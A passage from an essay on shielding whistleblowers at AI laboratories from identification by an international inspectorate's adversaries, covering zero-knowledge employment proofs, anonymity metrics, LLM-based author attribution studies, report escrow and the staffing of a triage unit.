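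A company could still leave people off the staff list or send impostors in their place. Baker and colleagues suggest catching this by checking publications and social media, testing whether visitors know what their job requires, and comparing each team's size with that of similar teams elsewhere. Coworkers who noticed a missing or false team member could also report it during their own visits. These checks would work better for researchers with public careers than for technicians with no online profile, or for a secret team whose members never met the declared staff.

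Coercion is harder to prevent than eavesdropping. Security officers could question everyone after each visit, or threaten a suspect's family beforehand. The building lets an employee speak without being overheard, but she still has to lie about it afterwards if she is questioned. The agreement should ban such questioning, and inspectors should ask about it at the next visit, though a frightened employee might deny that it had happened.

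Inviting the engineer back two weeks early for follow-up questions would also show the state who had interested the inspectors. They could instead wait for her next scheduled visit, or recall her whole department and interview everyone for the same length of time. If the matter were urgent, they could recall several departments, but each extra interview would give the laboratory more time to finish the job and erase the logs.

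## Proving employer or role without giving a name

Anyone who finds the address of an anonymous channel can write to it, including pranksters, rival companies and intelligence officers. If a state used outsiders to send 5,000 false reports, the triage unit could start with the few reports from people who had proved where they worked. Proof of employment might also persuade the officials who approve inspections to take an unnamed source seriously.

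Proof of a source's employer or role would not show that her report is true. A genuine employee may misunderstand what she saw, invent a claim out of spite, or write what a security officer tells her to write. She may also work in another building and know nothing about the training job. The triage unit should therefore use proof only to decide which reports to read first. It should still read reports that come without proof, since people at a secret site may be unable to prove where they work or what they do.

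The obvious ways to check a source's employer or role would expose her. Her employer could see a confirmation link sent to her work email, and a photograph of her staff badge would give the inspectorate her name. Cryptographers have developed several alternatives, some of which use existing records.

### How a company's server signs email

Most mail servers add a hidden signature to outgoing messages under DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM), a standard created to fight spam and forged senders. The server calculates a hash of the message text, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single letter. It then hashes this fingerprint together with the sender, recipient, subject and other header lines, and signs the result with the company's secret key. The company publishes the matching public key in the internet's directory of domain names, so anyone can check the signature. Large email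 providers have signed consistently since about 2017, according to *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Generalized Regular Expression Matching for Anonymized Email Verification* (Londhe, Gupta and colleagues, 2026).

A valid signature shows that the message passed through the company's server and that nobody has changed the signed parts since. It does not show who is submitting the message, so if the engineer once emailed a friend from work, the friend could submit that email and claim to be her.

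### A coded grocery list

Psst, the non-profit that checks its sources' identities, spent four months in 2025 working on this problem with Harvard's Applied Social Media Lab, which describes the resulting employment checks as prototypes. Trapp, in *Selfhood in the Shadows*, explains how the DKIM version works:

1. The tool generates a random grocery list.
2. The source sends the list from her work address to her private one.
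3. She downloads the email from her private inbox and uploads it to the tool.
4. A server checks the signature and the list, then gives her a credential that she can show to Psst or anyone else.

The friend could not pass this test with an old email, because the server chose the list before the source sent it.

The employer's mail system records the time, both addresses and the list itself. The message may look innocent, since many people email themselves reminders, but the tool's code is public, so a state could generate thousands of sample lists and search outgoing mail for anything similar. The message would also stand out if the engineer had never emailed a personal account from work before.

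This tool could also reveal the source's name to whoever runs the checking server, because the uploaded email contains her work address, which usually includes her name. The operator could promise to delete the email, but the source would have no way to check.

Another prototype infers the source's employer from their network. Large organizations own known blocks of internet addresses, so a visitor using one of those addresses probably works for the organization that owns it. The tool uses domain fronting to disguise the visit as traffic to a popular site, and the server issues a signed token. Trapp acknowledges that small organizations lack such blocks and that outsiders sometimes use a company's network. The method is too dangerous for sources at an AI laboratory, because an employer that decrypts its staff's web traffic could see the real destination.

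### Zero-knowledge proofs

ZK Email, an open-source project, avoids handing over the email. It uses a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. A classic example by the cryptographer Claus Schnorr uses the same kind of arithmetic as SecureDrop's clues, with remainders after division by 23. The prover has a secret number, *x* = 13, and has published 5¹³ = 21. She can prove that she knows *x* without revealing it:

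1. She picks a random number, *k* = 4, and sends 5⁴ = 4.
2. The verifier replies with a random challenge, *c* = 3.
3. She calculates *k* + *cx* = 4 + 3 × 13 = 43. Powers of 5 repeat every 22 steps here, so she subtracts 22 and sends 21.
4. The verifier checks that 5²¹ equals 4 × 21³. Both come to 14.

The verifier cannot work out *x* from her answer because he does not know *k*. Someone who did not know *x* could prepare an answer to only one challenge in advance, so they will almost certainly fail if the challenge comes from an enormous range of numbers. The prover can also calculate the challenge herself by hashing her first number together with a message. She then needs no reply from the verifier, and nobody can attach her proof to a different message.

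### Proving possession of a signed email

With ZK Email, the source proves that she has an email with a valid signature from a particular company, and that its text fits a given pattern. The proof can reveal "@company.com" while hiding the name in front of it and the rest of the message. Londhe and colleagues prove that if two emails have the same revealed text, nobody can tell from the proof which one the source used.

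The best email to use is one already in her private inbox, such as a payslip notice from the personnel department, because using it leaves no new trace at work. The pattern must match wording that only employees receive, since the company also sends signed emails to rejected job applicants. If the only suitable message is in her work mailbox, she has to export it, and the employer may log that. If she uses ProtonMail, an encrypted email service, she can prove only what is in the headers, because ProtonMail changes the structure of messages.

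Londhe and colleagues timed two versions of the software on a recent MacBook Pro with 48 gigabytes of memory, for emails of up to about 6,000 bytes.

| | Groth16 version | UltraHonk version |
|---|---|---|
| Time to create a proof | 6.9–33.0 seconds | 3.8–15.1 seconds |
| Time to check it | 0.19 seconds | 1.7–5.8 seconds |
| Size of the proof | 805 bytes | 14,080 bytes |
| Trusted setup | Needed for each type of proof | Not needed |

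The paper's introduction gives the 3.8 seconds alongside a checking time of about 200 milliseconds, but the two figures come from different versions. An inspectorate should choose UltraHonk. The inspectorate can wait a few seconds for each check, and it would avoid the trusted setup, a preparatory step that produces secret values. Anyone who kept those values could forge proofs. A source with an old laptop would wait longer than these figures suggest, and the software itself would be a trace if the police searched her computer.

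### What a dishonest mail server could do

The security proofs assume that the mail servers at both ends are honest. An inspectorate cannot assume this, because the employer's server holds the DKIM signing key. A laboratory acting for the state could sign an email from any employee, real or invented, and use it to pass either Psst's test or ZK Email's. DKIM therefore stops outsiders from posing as employees, but it does not stop the organization under suspicion from doing so.

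The provider of the source's private mailbox can also read the email and create a proof from it. Some applications derive a number from the email to stop people from using the same email twice. Londhe and colleagues warn that the receiving server can link this number to the account. An inspectorate that used such numbers would have to keep them secret.

Companies typically change their DKIM keys every six to 24 months, so the inspectorate would need to save the public keys of every declared laboratory. It should fetch them from several countries, because a state that controls a network could supply a false key. *The DKIM Public Key Archive*, a post by the ZK Email project, describes a collection of keys from about 9,000 domains. The blog post *Ok Google* asks Google to publish its old secret keys so that thieves could no longer prove stolen emails are genuine. If a laboratory did the same,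 anyone could forge its old emails, which would make them worthless as proof.

### Proving what a website shows

A source could also prove her employer through a website where she has confirmed her work email address. LinkedIn and GitHub both let users do this, and the Harvard team built a browser extension that proves an account has a confirmed work address without giving the user's name. Trapp points out that former employees can use it too, if they confirmed the address before they left.

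A screenshot would not be enough proof, because anyone can edit one. A source could also forge a copy of an encrypted connection. Secure websites use a protocol called TLS, which gives the browser and the site the same key, so she could write a false page and authenticate it herself. *DECO* (2019) solves this without any help from the website. The source's browser and a verifier set up the connection together, and each holds only part of the key. The browser fetches the page and commits to the encrypted copy, so it cannot substitute another later. The source then reveals the company's domain and proves that it appeared on that page. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), TLSNotary, which the Harvard extension uses, is the Ethereum Foundation's implementation of this method.

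A second party must take part while the connection is open, as TLSNotary's *Zero-knowledge ≠ trustless* (2026) explains, so Trapp's statement that the process happens entirely on the user's own device is misleading. If the inspectorate is that party, it need not trust anyone else. However, it cannot pass the proof on, because outsiders would have to trust that the inspectorate had not invented the session with the source's help. This would be a nuisance when the inspectorate asked a council to approve an inspection, but it would protect the source, because anyone who stole the record could not use it as independent proof.

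The employer sees nothing if she does this at home on a private computer. To the website, it looks like an ordinary login, although TLSNotary's *Frequently Asked Questions* say the timing might differ. A state could ask LinkedIn which of the laboratory's employees logged in that evening.

The method also requires uploading a lot of data. TLSNotary's developers estimated that a protocol upgrade planned for 2025 would require about 25 megabytes per session, plus 10 megabytes for each kilobyte sent to the site and 0.04 for each kilobyte received. A one-kilobyte request with a 100-kilobyte reply would therefore require uploading about 39 megabytes, which would be slow over Tor and easy to notice in an internet provider's records.

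*DECO* also has a proxy mode, in which the verifier relays and records the encrypted traffic. This uses much less data, but LinkedIn would see a login to a named account from the inspectorate's network address. The inspectorate should avoid this mode unless it can route the connection through an address that nobody associates with it.

TLSNotary is unfinished. It supports only TLS 1.2, an older version of the protocol. Its developer, PSE, lists work on TLS 1.3 as paused on its roadmap and plans a production release for the second half of 2026. *πCreds* (2026) reports that other systems of this type are already in production.

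A source could hide even her employer's name. *Anonymous Domain Ownership* (Lauinger, Ernstberger and Steinhorst) describes a way for the owner of a web domain to prove that the domain is on a public list without revealing which one it is. An inspectorate could adapt this so that a source proved only that she worked for one of the declared laboratories. The benefit would be small if her report named the laboratory.

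### Ring signatures and group signatures

Rivest, Shamir and Tauman introduced ring signatures in *How to Leak a Secret* (2001). The source chooses a group of people who each have a public key, and signs so that any of them could have been the signer.

Suppose the ring consists of the engineer and two colleagues. She picks a random number for each colleague and transforms it with that colleague's public key. The three transformed numbers must satisfy an equation tied to her report, so she solves it for the third, her own. She needs her secret key to find the starting number that her public key would turn into this result. To check the signature, the inspectorate transforms all three starting numbers with the public keys and confirms that the equation holds. It cannot tell who solved the equation, however much computing power it has.

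An employee can make a ring signature without her colleagues' consent or knowledge, but they need public keys, and most employees have none. Some engineers publish their server login keys on GitHub, but a ring made from those would be much smaller than the staff. A basic ring signature also lets one employee sign 50 reports that seem to come from 50 people.

A signer who wants to claim the report later, perhaps to support an asylum application, can generate her colleagues' numbers from a secret seed and reveal the seed when she is safe. If the police found it first, they would have proof that she wrote the report.

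Group signatures, which Chaum and van Heyst proposed in 1991, require a manager who enrols members and gives each a key. Anyone can check that a member signed a message, but the manager can find out which one. If the laboratory managed the group, it could name the source at once. If the inspectorate did, a hostile state could identify the source by breaking into one office. Neither arrangement is acceptable, but some later schemes do not let the manager identify signers.

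### Anonymous credentials

An anonymous credential is a signed statement, such as "this person works at laboratory A", that the holder can show without revealing who she is. As *An operational architecture for privacy-by-design in public service applications* (2020) describes, the issuer typically makes a blind signature, meaning it signs the credential without seeing the final version. The holder later gives a zero-knowledge proof that she has such a signature. The issuer and the verifier cannot match the signing to the proof even if they compare records, provided she connects through an anonymous channel such as Tor.

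A laboratory that is hiding something is unlikely to issue credentials for reporting it, but the source might convert a credential she already has. *Privacy-Preserving Authentication* (2025) notes recent work at Google and Microsoft that turns ordinary signed credentials into anonymous ones. This could work if the laboratory's digital staff cards carried a standard signature, though a dishonest laboratory could also sign cards for people who do not exist.

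The inspectorate could also issue credentials itself, but a thief who stole its signing key could then create any number of them unnoticed. *zk-creds*, by Rosenberg, White and colleagues, avoids signing keys. It puts each credential on a list, which can be public, and the holder proves that hers is one of the entries. Anyone can see an unauthorized addition, and the list's keeper can remove it. In a demonstration, users turned the data in a US passport into a credential and proved they were over 18 in less than 150 milliseconds.

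### A worked example with 1,024 employees

Suppose a laboratory declares 1,024 employees, and all of them make the routine visits that Baker and colleagues propose. During the visit, each employee receives a card that generates a long random secret, *s*. The inspectorate records only the secret's hash, *H*(*s*), from which nobody can recover *s*.

The 1,024 hashes are the leaves of a hash tree. The inspectorate hashes them in pairs to get 512 values, hashes those in pairs to get 256, and after ten rounds has a single value, the root. It publishes the root and the leaves.

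To show that her leaf is in the tree, the engineer could reveal it together with the ten neighbouring hashes that lead from it to the root. If each hash is 32 bytes long, the neighbours take up only 320 bytes. But this would show which leaf is hers, and the inspectorate or the laboratory might know who registered it. She therefore keeps *s*, the leaf and the neighbours secret, and gives a zero-knowledge proof of two statements:

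- She knows a secret *s* and ten neighbouring hashes that lead from *H*(*s*) to the published root.
- The tag she is showing equals *H*(*s*, period) for the same *s*, where the period is, say, "first quarter of 2028".

The proof covers 12 hash calculations: one for the leaf, ten for the path and one for the tag. The sender also ties the proof to her report so that nobody can reuse it with another. The inspectorate learns that the holder of one of 1,024 credentials sent the report, but not which holder.

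If she writes twice in the same quarter, both reports carry the same tag, so staff know they come from the same credential. Reports with different tags that quarter come from different credentials. Tags would also help a system like Psst's, which holds reports back until others match them, by preventing one person from supplying all the matches. Her tag changes the next quarter, and nobody can connect it to the old one without knowing *s*. But if she kept using the same mailbox, it would still connect them.

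Changing tags every quarter is a reasonable compromise, and it would fit a schedule of quarterly visits. If tags changed weekly, one loyal employee could pose as 13 different people in a quarter. Yearly tags would let staff connect everything a reporter sent in a year, and the combination might identify her.

The secret must be long. If it were a six-digit number, an attacker could try all million possibilities and match every leaf to its tag. Everyone must also use the same root. Otherwise a corrupt official could send the engineer the root of a false tree in which she was the only real person, so she should compare copies of the root from several sources. She also needs the current neighbours of her leaf. Rosenberg and colleagues let users ask the issuer for these, but such a request would show which leaf was hers. It would be safer to download the whole list, which is only 32 kilobytes.

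Tags can also incriminate her later. If a state seized all 1,024 cards and stole the tags from the triage unit, it could calculate every employee's tag for that quarter in less than a second and identify her by matching them against the stolen ones. The inspectorate should therefore issue new secrets at each visit, have the cards erase the old ones, and delete old tags as soon as it no longer needs them.

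| Method | Who must cooperate | What the employer can record | Who could identify the source later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psst's coded email | The operator of the checking server | An email from work to a private address | The operator, or an employer that recognizes the list |
| ZK Email | Nobody | Nothing new, if the email is already in a private inbox | Her email provider, if it can obtain a number derived from the email |
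| TLSNotary | A verifier who is online at the time | Nothing, if she uses an outside website at home | The website, by comparing login times |
| Ring signature | Nobody, but colleagues need public keys | Nothing | Anyone who finds a saved seed |
| Group signature | A manager | Her enrolment, if the employer is the manager | The manager |
| Blindly signed credential | The issuer | Her request, if the employer is the issuer | Nobody from the proof alone |
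| Hash tree with tags | Whoever keeps the list | That she is on the list, like everyone else | Anyone who obtains both her secret and the tags |

### Roles and leavers

The leaf could also include a role, so that the engineer could prove she was a researcher rather than a cook. She should claim the broadest role that supports her report, because a narrow one might leave only a handful of suspects. The inspectorate should define a few broad categories, because if the laboratory chose the job titles, it could give everyone a different one, and her role would then identify her.

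When an employee leaves, the inspectorate can revoke their credential by removing their leaf and recalculating the ten hashes above it. It should not do this whenever the laboratory asks, because a state that could see whether an unknown source was still sending valid proofs could use removals to identify them. The state could have half of the employees removed from the list, see whether the proofs stopped, and repeat the test on the half that contained the source. Ten rounds would identify one person among 1,024. The inspectorate should therefore make all removals together at the end of each quarter, and only after confirming that the people have left.

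Former employees are valuable sources because they may be freer to speak and may have moved abroad. The inspectorate could move their leaves to a separate list that stays valid for several years. They would then need to prove only that they once worked at the laboratory. Since they no longer make routine visits, they would keep the same secret for longer, so a seized card would put them in more danger. Someone who left before the inspectorate existed could use an old signed email or a confirmed LinkedIn address instead.

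### Missing and invented employees

A state that runs a secret data centre will not put its electricians on the list, and they may not have company email either, so none of these methods would help them much.

The state could also do the opposite and pad the list. Suppose it invented 300 of the 1,024 people named. The engineer believes she is one of 1,024, but the state knows that only 724 are real. It also holds 300 valid credentials, which it can use to send false reports or contradict true ones. A public list shows how many credentials exist, but not whether each belongs to a real person. The inspectors would have to find that out during visits, using the checks on impostors that Baker and colleagues suggest. Until they had done so, the triage unit should not treat matching reports from many credentials as strong evidence.

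### Credentials taken by force

A state could order its employees to hand over their cards, or arrest one person and use hers. The inspectorate would then receive a valid proof from a security officer. Some anonymous credential systems discourage lending by identifying anyone who uses a credential too often, and *zk-creds* offers this as an option. An inspectorate must not turn it on, because an officer with a stolen card could exceed the limit on purpose. It should instead treat reports with the same tag as coming from one source.

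In 2005, Juels, Catalano and Jakobsson proposed a defence for online voting in which the voter gives a coercer a fake credential that looks real, and the system silently ignores any vote cast with it. This defence would be hard to combine with a public hash tree, since an officer could hash the secret they were given and check whether the result was among the leaves. The inspectorate would need to keep the leaves private, which would make it easier for a corrupt official to add false ones.

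The agreement should therefore forbid employers and governments from asking for the cards, and inspectors should ask during visits whether anyone has done so. If inspectors learned that officers had collected a department's cards, they could replace all the secrets and distrust any proof from that department since the previous visit, but they might not learn of it for three months.

### Checking a source by asking questions

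Staff can also test what a source knows. They might ask the engineer how the laboratory schedules its jobs, what happens when a machine fails, or which of two plausible descriptions of the building is wrong. She needs no special software to answer, and an electrician who isn't on any list can answer questions about his work. Good answers also support the report better than a credential does, because they show that the source knows the subject and isn't just on the payroll.

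Questioning a source to check her employer or role only works if the inspectorate knows some of the answers, and it may know almost nothing about a secret site. A state could also have a real engineer coach an impostor or answer for him. Each exchange requires the source to log in again and reveal more identifying details, whereas she can send a zero-knowledge proof with her first message and reveal only what she chose to prove.

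The two methods are best at different stages. A proof could help staff decide which submissions to pick out during a flood of reports, and questions could then establish whether the source knows about the training job. Psst already has people answer a few questions for its legal team before they deposit information. An inspectorate could likewise put a short set of optional questions on its submission page for sources to answer in their first message. As in the interviews at the secure building, everyone should get the same questions.

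## Measuring how much anonymity a small team leaves

Encryption hides what a source writes, and Tor hides where she writes from, but neither changes how many people knew the fact she reports. Suppose the engineer reports the start time of the undeclared training job, which only eight people knew. If the laboratory learns of the disclosure, it has eight suspects, however well the channel worked. *Plausible Deniability Guarantees for Whistleblowers* (Richter and Kusner, 2026) points out that an investigation soon after a confidential report can reveal the source if few employees had the information.

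An inspectorate cannot make the group larger, but it can help a source estimate her danger before she sends anything.

### Counting suspects who are not equally likely

Investigators rarely suspect everyone equally, so a simple count of suspects can mislead. Serjantov and Danezis, in *Towards an Information Theoretic Metric for Anonymity*, proposed using entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Each suspect gets a probability *p*, the observer's estimate that this person is the source. The probabilities add up to 1, and the entropy, in bits, is

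*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

where Σ means adding up the terms for all suspects. Two equally likely suspects give one bit, and eight give three. Serjantov and Danezis called *H* itself the effective size of the anonymity set. Andersson and Lundin, in *On the Fundamentals of Anonymity Metrics*, object that *H* does not match a count of people, since ten equally likely suspects give 3.32. It is easier to define the effective size as 2^*H*, which gives 10 for those ten suspects and 1 when the observer is certain. For unequal suspicions, it gives the number of equally likely suspects that would leave the observer just as uncertain.

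Of the eight people who knew the start time, suppose access logs show that only three opened the scheduling page. The engineer is one of them, and she once complained to her manager about the project. If an investigator thinks this makes her three times as likely to report as either colleague, the suspicions are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2:

*H* = 0.6 × 0.737 + 0.2 × 2.322 + 0.2 × 2.322 = 1.37 bits

The effective size is 2^1.37, or about 2.6 people.

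A month later, she reports a violation on a different project. If the state believes that one person sent both reports, it can rule out anyone who did not know about both projects. Suppose this rules out one of her colleagues. The remaining suspicions rise to 0.75 and 0.25, and the effective size falls to 1.8. This could happen even if 40 people knew about the second project, as long as that colleague wasn't one of them.

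| What the state knows | Suspicions | *H* in bits | Effective size | Highest suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight people knew | 0.125 each | 3.00 | 8.0 | 12.5% |
| Three of them opened the page | 0.33 each | 1.58 | 3.0 | 33% |
| One of the three had complained | 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 1.37 | 2.6 | 60% |
| One colleague did not know about the second project | 0.75, 0.25 | 0.81 | 1.8 | 75% |

A group can have a large effective size even when one member is a prime suspect. In *Measuring Anonymity Revisited*, Tóth, Hornák and Vajda compare 20 equally likely suspects with a group of 101 in which one person has a probability of 50% and the others 0.5% each. Both groups have an entropy of 4.32 bits, and so an effective size of 20, but an investigator who accuses the prime suspect in the larger group will be right half the time.

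Tóth and his co-authors prefer to measure the highest single probability. They show that if nobody's probability exceeds 5%, the entropy is at least that of 20 equally likely suspects. Andersson and Lundin criticize this measure because it ignores how suspicion is spread among everyone else. That spread matters less to a source, who mainly wants to know how likely the state is to pick her. An inspectorate should therefore use the highest probability to decide whether a report is too dangerous, and the effective size to compare versions of it.

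Neither number predicts what the state will do. An employer that must defend a dismissal in court may need more than a 60% suspicion, but a security service might arrest all three people who opened the page.

### Clues in facts and documents

Forty people may know which building houses the machines and 30 may know who supplied them, but perhaps only four know both. A source can lower the risk of being identified by rounding figures and replacing an internal nickname with a plain description.

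Documents add access logs and file metadata to these clues, and a photograph can carry the phone's model and location.

An employer can also give each reader a slightly different copy. If ten sentences each have two possible wordings, there are 1,024 combinations, enough for every employee of the laboratory in the earlier example. Retyping the text does not remove these marks, but paraphrasing it usually does, unless the employer has changed a fact, such as giving one person a start time of 21:40 and another 21:45.

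Paper is no safer, because many colour laser printers print a pattern of tiny yellow dots on each page. The dots can encode the printer's serial number and the time of printing, which an employer can compare with its print logs.

### The Reality Winner case

In 2017, investigators identified Reality Winner, an American intelligence contractor, mainly from office records. FBI agent Garrick (2017) states in *Affidavit in Support of Application for Arrest Warrant* that she printed a Top Secret report at a government agency's facility in Georgia on about 9 May. A few days later she mailed it to The Intercept, a news outlet. On 30 May, the outlet contacted the agency about a planned story and gave it a copy of the report.

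The agency noticed creases in the pages, which suggested that someone had printed them and carried them out by hand. An internal audit found that six people had printed the report. The agency checked their desk computers and found that only Winner had exchanged emails with the outlet. According to BuzzFeed News' *A Federal Government Contractor Has Been Charged With Leaking To The Intercept*, those emails were only a confirmation and a request for a podcast transcript. On 3 June, four days after the outlet contacted the agency, Winner admitted to Garrick that she had sent the document.

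Winner mailed the document, so encryption could not have helped her. The print log narrowed the suspects to six, and an exchange about a podcast distinguished her from the other five. Security researchers later found printer dots on the copy The Intercept published, but Garrick's affidavit does not mention them, and the audit was enough to identify her without them.

The journalists also gave investigators clues. According to Gizmodo, the warrant alleges that a reporter asked another contractor to help verify the document and mentioned that the envelope was postmarked in Augusta, where Winner lived. The contractor reported the conversation to a US agency. An inspectorate should never show a source's document to the state it came from, even to ask whether it is genuine, and it should not tell outside experts how the document arrived.

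### Recognizing an author with a language model

Writing style has become a much stronger clue to the identity of people who publish a lot. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave language models a single text and asked who wrote it, without providing web access, a list of candidates or writing samples for comparison. In the most relevant test, the models tried to identify who wrote each of 15,136 peer reviews, which came from 3,342 reviewers for ICML 2020, a machine learning conference. Neither the reviews nor the reviewers' names had been public. Claude Fable 5.2, an Anthropic model, named the right person for 55% of the reviews, and four other models did so for between 5% and 49%.

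Many researchers at AI laboratories have published as much as these reviewers. The risk of being identified depends on how much of a person's writing the model was trained on. Desai and colleagues estimated this by having the model rate its familiarity with each name. Fable identified the author of 76% of the reviews by people it rated most familiar and none of those by people it rated unfamiliar. Longer texts were also easier to attribute. With short stories and novel excerpts, the model named the author of 14% of texts under 500 words and 43% of those over 4,000.

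An electrician who has published nothing is at little risk from this method. But a laboratory investigating a leak already has a short list of suspects. In *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, Gloire and Mitra (2026) tested something closer to this situation by giving a model the title and abstract of a scientific paper and the names of five researchers in the field, one of whom had written it. Qwen2.5-72B ranked the true author first 42% of the time, compared with 20% for a random guess. Twenty graduate researchers managed 11%, which is worse than chance, so this comparison is weak evidence of how much better the model is than a skilled investigator.

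The model did worse when the five candidates' work overlapped more closely. Its shortlist then averaged 2.8 names and included the true author 51% of the time, about as often as a random pick of the same number of names would. The eight people in the engineer's group have even more in common, so their subject matter would not distinguish them. Their writing style might, but titles and abstracts contain too little of it for this experiment to test that.

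A state could also search for the facts in a report. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents with web access anonymized summaries of users' posts on Hacker News, a technology forum. The agents identified 226 of 338 users, for $1 to $4 each, and 90% of the names they gave were correct. The researchers acknowledge that these users were easier to identify than most because all had linked to their LinkedIn profiles. In a harder test, the agents appear to have identified nine of 33 scientists from partly redacted interviews about their work. An engineer who describes her past projects to show she is credible would provide the same kind of clues.

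Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent*, had far less success with news articles when their agent had to search the web for candidates. Its list of 20 possible authors included the right one for only 1.2% of articles. With a prepared database of authors and writing samples, the figure rose to 78.1%. This puts a source at risk because her employer's email archive is such a database.

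An AI laboratory could also train one of its own models on its staff's emails and remove any tendency to refuse, although the models that Desai and colleagues tested refused fewer than 2% of requests. None of these experiments tested a model on a handful of coworkers with years of email from each, so the risk in a small team is unknown.

A match would not prove that the suspect wrote the report. Desai and colleagues asked Claude Opus 5.5 to imitate Reddit users, given only their usernames and the forum. The model attributed at least one of its own imitations to the imitated user for 45% of the 166 users it knew well and had already identified from real comments. A state could imitate someone's style this way to frame them, or to send the inspectorate a false report that seems to come from a known employee. The triage unit should therefore never treat style as evidence of who sent a report.

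### Saying less, rewriting and waiting

The safest report often gives a location and no document. If the engineer writes only that building 4 contains undeclared machines, and 300 people know this, an investigator who suspects them equally gives each a 0.3% probability of being the source. The inspectors can then look for the logs themselves. Baker and colleagues want whistleblower programmes to be narrow in scope, which would also protect trade secrets. But a bare location may not persuade the officials who approve inspections, and the inspectors may have to search an entire building. Such a report also gives the engineer little protection if only eight people know that the building exists.

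Rewriting a report can make its style harder to recognize. Desai and colleagues had another model reword texts to disguise the author while keeping the meaning. For private peer reviews, the share of correctly identified authors fell from about 41% to 15%. For scientific papers it fell only from 35% to 31%, probably because the authors could still be identified from the content. Well-known writers also gained little protection. Of 34 stories by authors very familiar to Claude Opus 5.5, the model attributed 32 correctly before the rewriting and an average of 27.5 afterwards.

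Zhang and Zhang suggest a more targeted method, in which an agent works out which features identify the author and then gives instructions for changing them. The source can follow the instructions by hand. She should not paste her report into a commercial AI service, because it might belong to the laboratory she is accusing. A model on her own computer avoids that risk but leaves software for the police to find, and it might change a technical detail without her noticing. The short set of questions on the inspectorate's submission page would be a simpler remedy, since brief answers leave little room for personal style.

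Waiting helps if more people will soon learn the fact. If a briefing next week will raise the number who know it from eight to 40, each person's equal share of suspicion will fall from 12.5% to 2.5%. A delay also puts time between the report and the day she opened the scheduling page, although the log entry remains. But if she waits, the training run may finish and the laboratory may erase the evidence before inspectors arrive.

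### Holding a report until others match it

A source may also prefer to wait until someone else comes forward. In *Information Escrows* (2012), the legal scholars Ian Ayres and Cait Unkovic proposed an intermediary that holds an allegation and forwards it only after receiving a matching one, so nobody has to be the first to accuse. Callisto, an American non-profit, built such a system for survivors of sexual assault at universities. It matches reports that name the same perpetrator.

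Psst's digital safe does something similar for whistleblowers, who tag their reports with a company and an issue such as "fraud" or "AI safety". Harvard's Applied Social Media Lab built a prototype called the Rendezvous Protocol, which encrypts each report and splits it into fragments held by independent servers. The servers release the fragments to the recipient only when enough reports have the same tags. Whistleblowers can also ask for proof from secure hardware in a server's processor that the server is running the right program.

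Matching works best when many people have seen the same wrongdoing. Suppose five people know about the training job, and each has a 10% chance of reporting it, regardless of what the others do. The chance that at least one will report is 41%, but the chance that two or more will is only 8%. If two reports were required, the inspectorate would therefore miss four out of five cases it would otherwise have heard about. The chance of three or more reports is below 1%. Among 100 people with the same willingness to report, a threshold of two would almost always be met.

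An escrow might make people more willing to report, but in the team of five it would have to raise each person's chance of reporting from 10% to about 27% to make up for the reports it holds back. Mismatched tags would make this harder, for example if one engineer chose "AI safety" and another chose "fraud" for the same violation.

Matching can also weaken anonymity. If the state knows that the inspectorate waits for two reports, it can infer from an inspection that at least two of the five have reported, which raises the average suspicion from 20% to 40%. Having a second source may still make both accounts more credible and retaliation more awkward. A loyal employee could also deposit a false report to see whether it triggers an inspection, which would suggest that a colleague had already deposited a real one.

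The inspectorate should therefore make matching optional and let the source set a date on which the system either forwards her report or deletes it. It should advise people in very small teams not to rely on a match. Routine visits to the secure building would suit them better.

### Advising a source before she reports

Beri and Baker recommend that an AI whistleblower office advise people who are considering a report, and they suggest mandatory training to make the office known. The inspectorate could teach every declared employee a simple way to estimate their exposure, and publish the same instructions widely for people it has no access to. It should not put the questions in an online form, because the answers would themselves be clues. A source can do the calculation in her head:

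1. Decide which facts to report, and count the people who know all of them, including yourself.
2. If records show who opened the file or attended the meeting, and you are among them, count only those people.
3. If you have reported before, leave out anyone who could not have written both reports.
4. Give each remaining person one point. Give yourself three if you have complained about the project or had any contact with a journalist or the inspectorate.
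5. Divide your points by the total. The result is a rough estimate of how strongly an investigator would suspect you.
6. Leave out the fact that the fewest people know, and calculate again.

For the engineer and her two colleagues, the share is three points out of five, or 60%. If her report identifies only the building, the share is three out of 302, or about 1%.

No research establishes a safe level of suspicion, so the inspectorate would have to choose limits and explain them. For someone who could go to prison, it might advise reporting only if the estimate is below 5%. Between 5% and 20%, she could wait for more people to learn the fact, or give less detail. Above 20%, she should not use the online channel. She could instead speak to an inspector during a routine visit, or to a lawyer abroad if she can reach one safely. Someone who risks only dismissal might accept higher limits.

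Under these limits, most members of a five-person team could not report online what only their team knows, even though such a team may know about the most serious violations. The inspectorate should accept this loss and tell people about it, because a source who trusts the encryption may not realize how few suspects there are.

Even when the estimated risk of identification is low, the source should wait if someone has already questioned her about a leak, if she would have to open a file she does not normally use, or if a manager has told her a surprising secret in private, which may be a test. She should also treat her estimate as a minimum, because she can't count the logs and marked copies she doesn't know about.

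## Staffing the unit that receives and sorts reports

The staff who read a source's report can expose her, even if 300 people know the information in it. The triage unit sees her original words, decides what to ask her, and chooses what other officials learn. It needs enough people to read every report promptly, but each additional reader is another person a government could recruit.

In *Whistleblower Protections Comments*, a response to a draft Californian report on AI policy, Bullock and Arnold (2025) recommend a designated office with set procedures for receiving, processing, sharing and acting on disclosures. Without one, they expect that there would be no clear chain of command and that officials may overlook critical information. They do not explain how to design the office, so the workflow, staff numbers and controls suggested below are inferences from how existing bodies work.

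### From arrival to hand-over

Suppose the engineer writes that an undeclared training job began in building 4 at 21:40 on 3 March. Two case officers open her report together on the isolated computer. They give it a random number and record the week it arrived, but not the hour. At the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial markets, at least two attorneys likewise evaluate each tip, according to the National Law Review.

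They then retype it as a working version, replacing the exact time with "early March" and leaving out the job's internal nickname. They keep the original, because the details they removed may later help show that the source is an insider.

Next, staff rate the report's urgency by asking whether the violation is continuing, whether the laboratory could soon erase the evidence, and whether the source is in danger. A report about a training run in progress should get a full assessment the same day, whereas one about chips bought last year could wait a week.

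A technical analyst reads the working version and judges whether the claim is plausible. If the exact start time needs to be compared with power records, the case officers can do that themselves and give the analyst only the result. The case officers also write any questions for the source and leave them in her mailbox.

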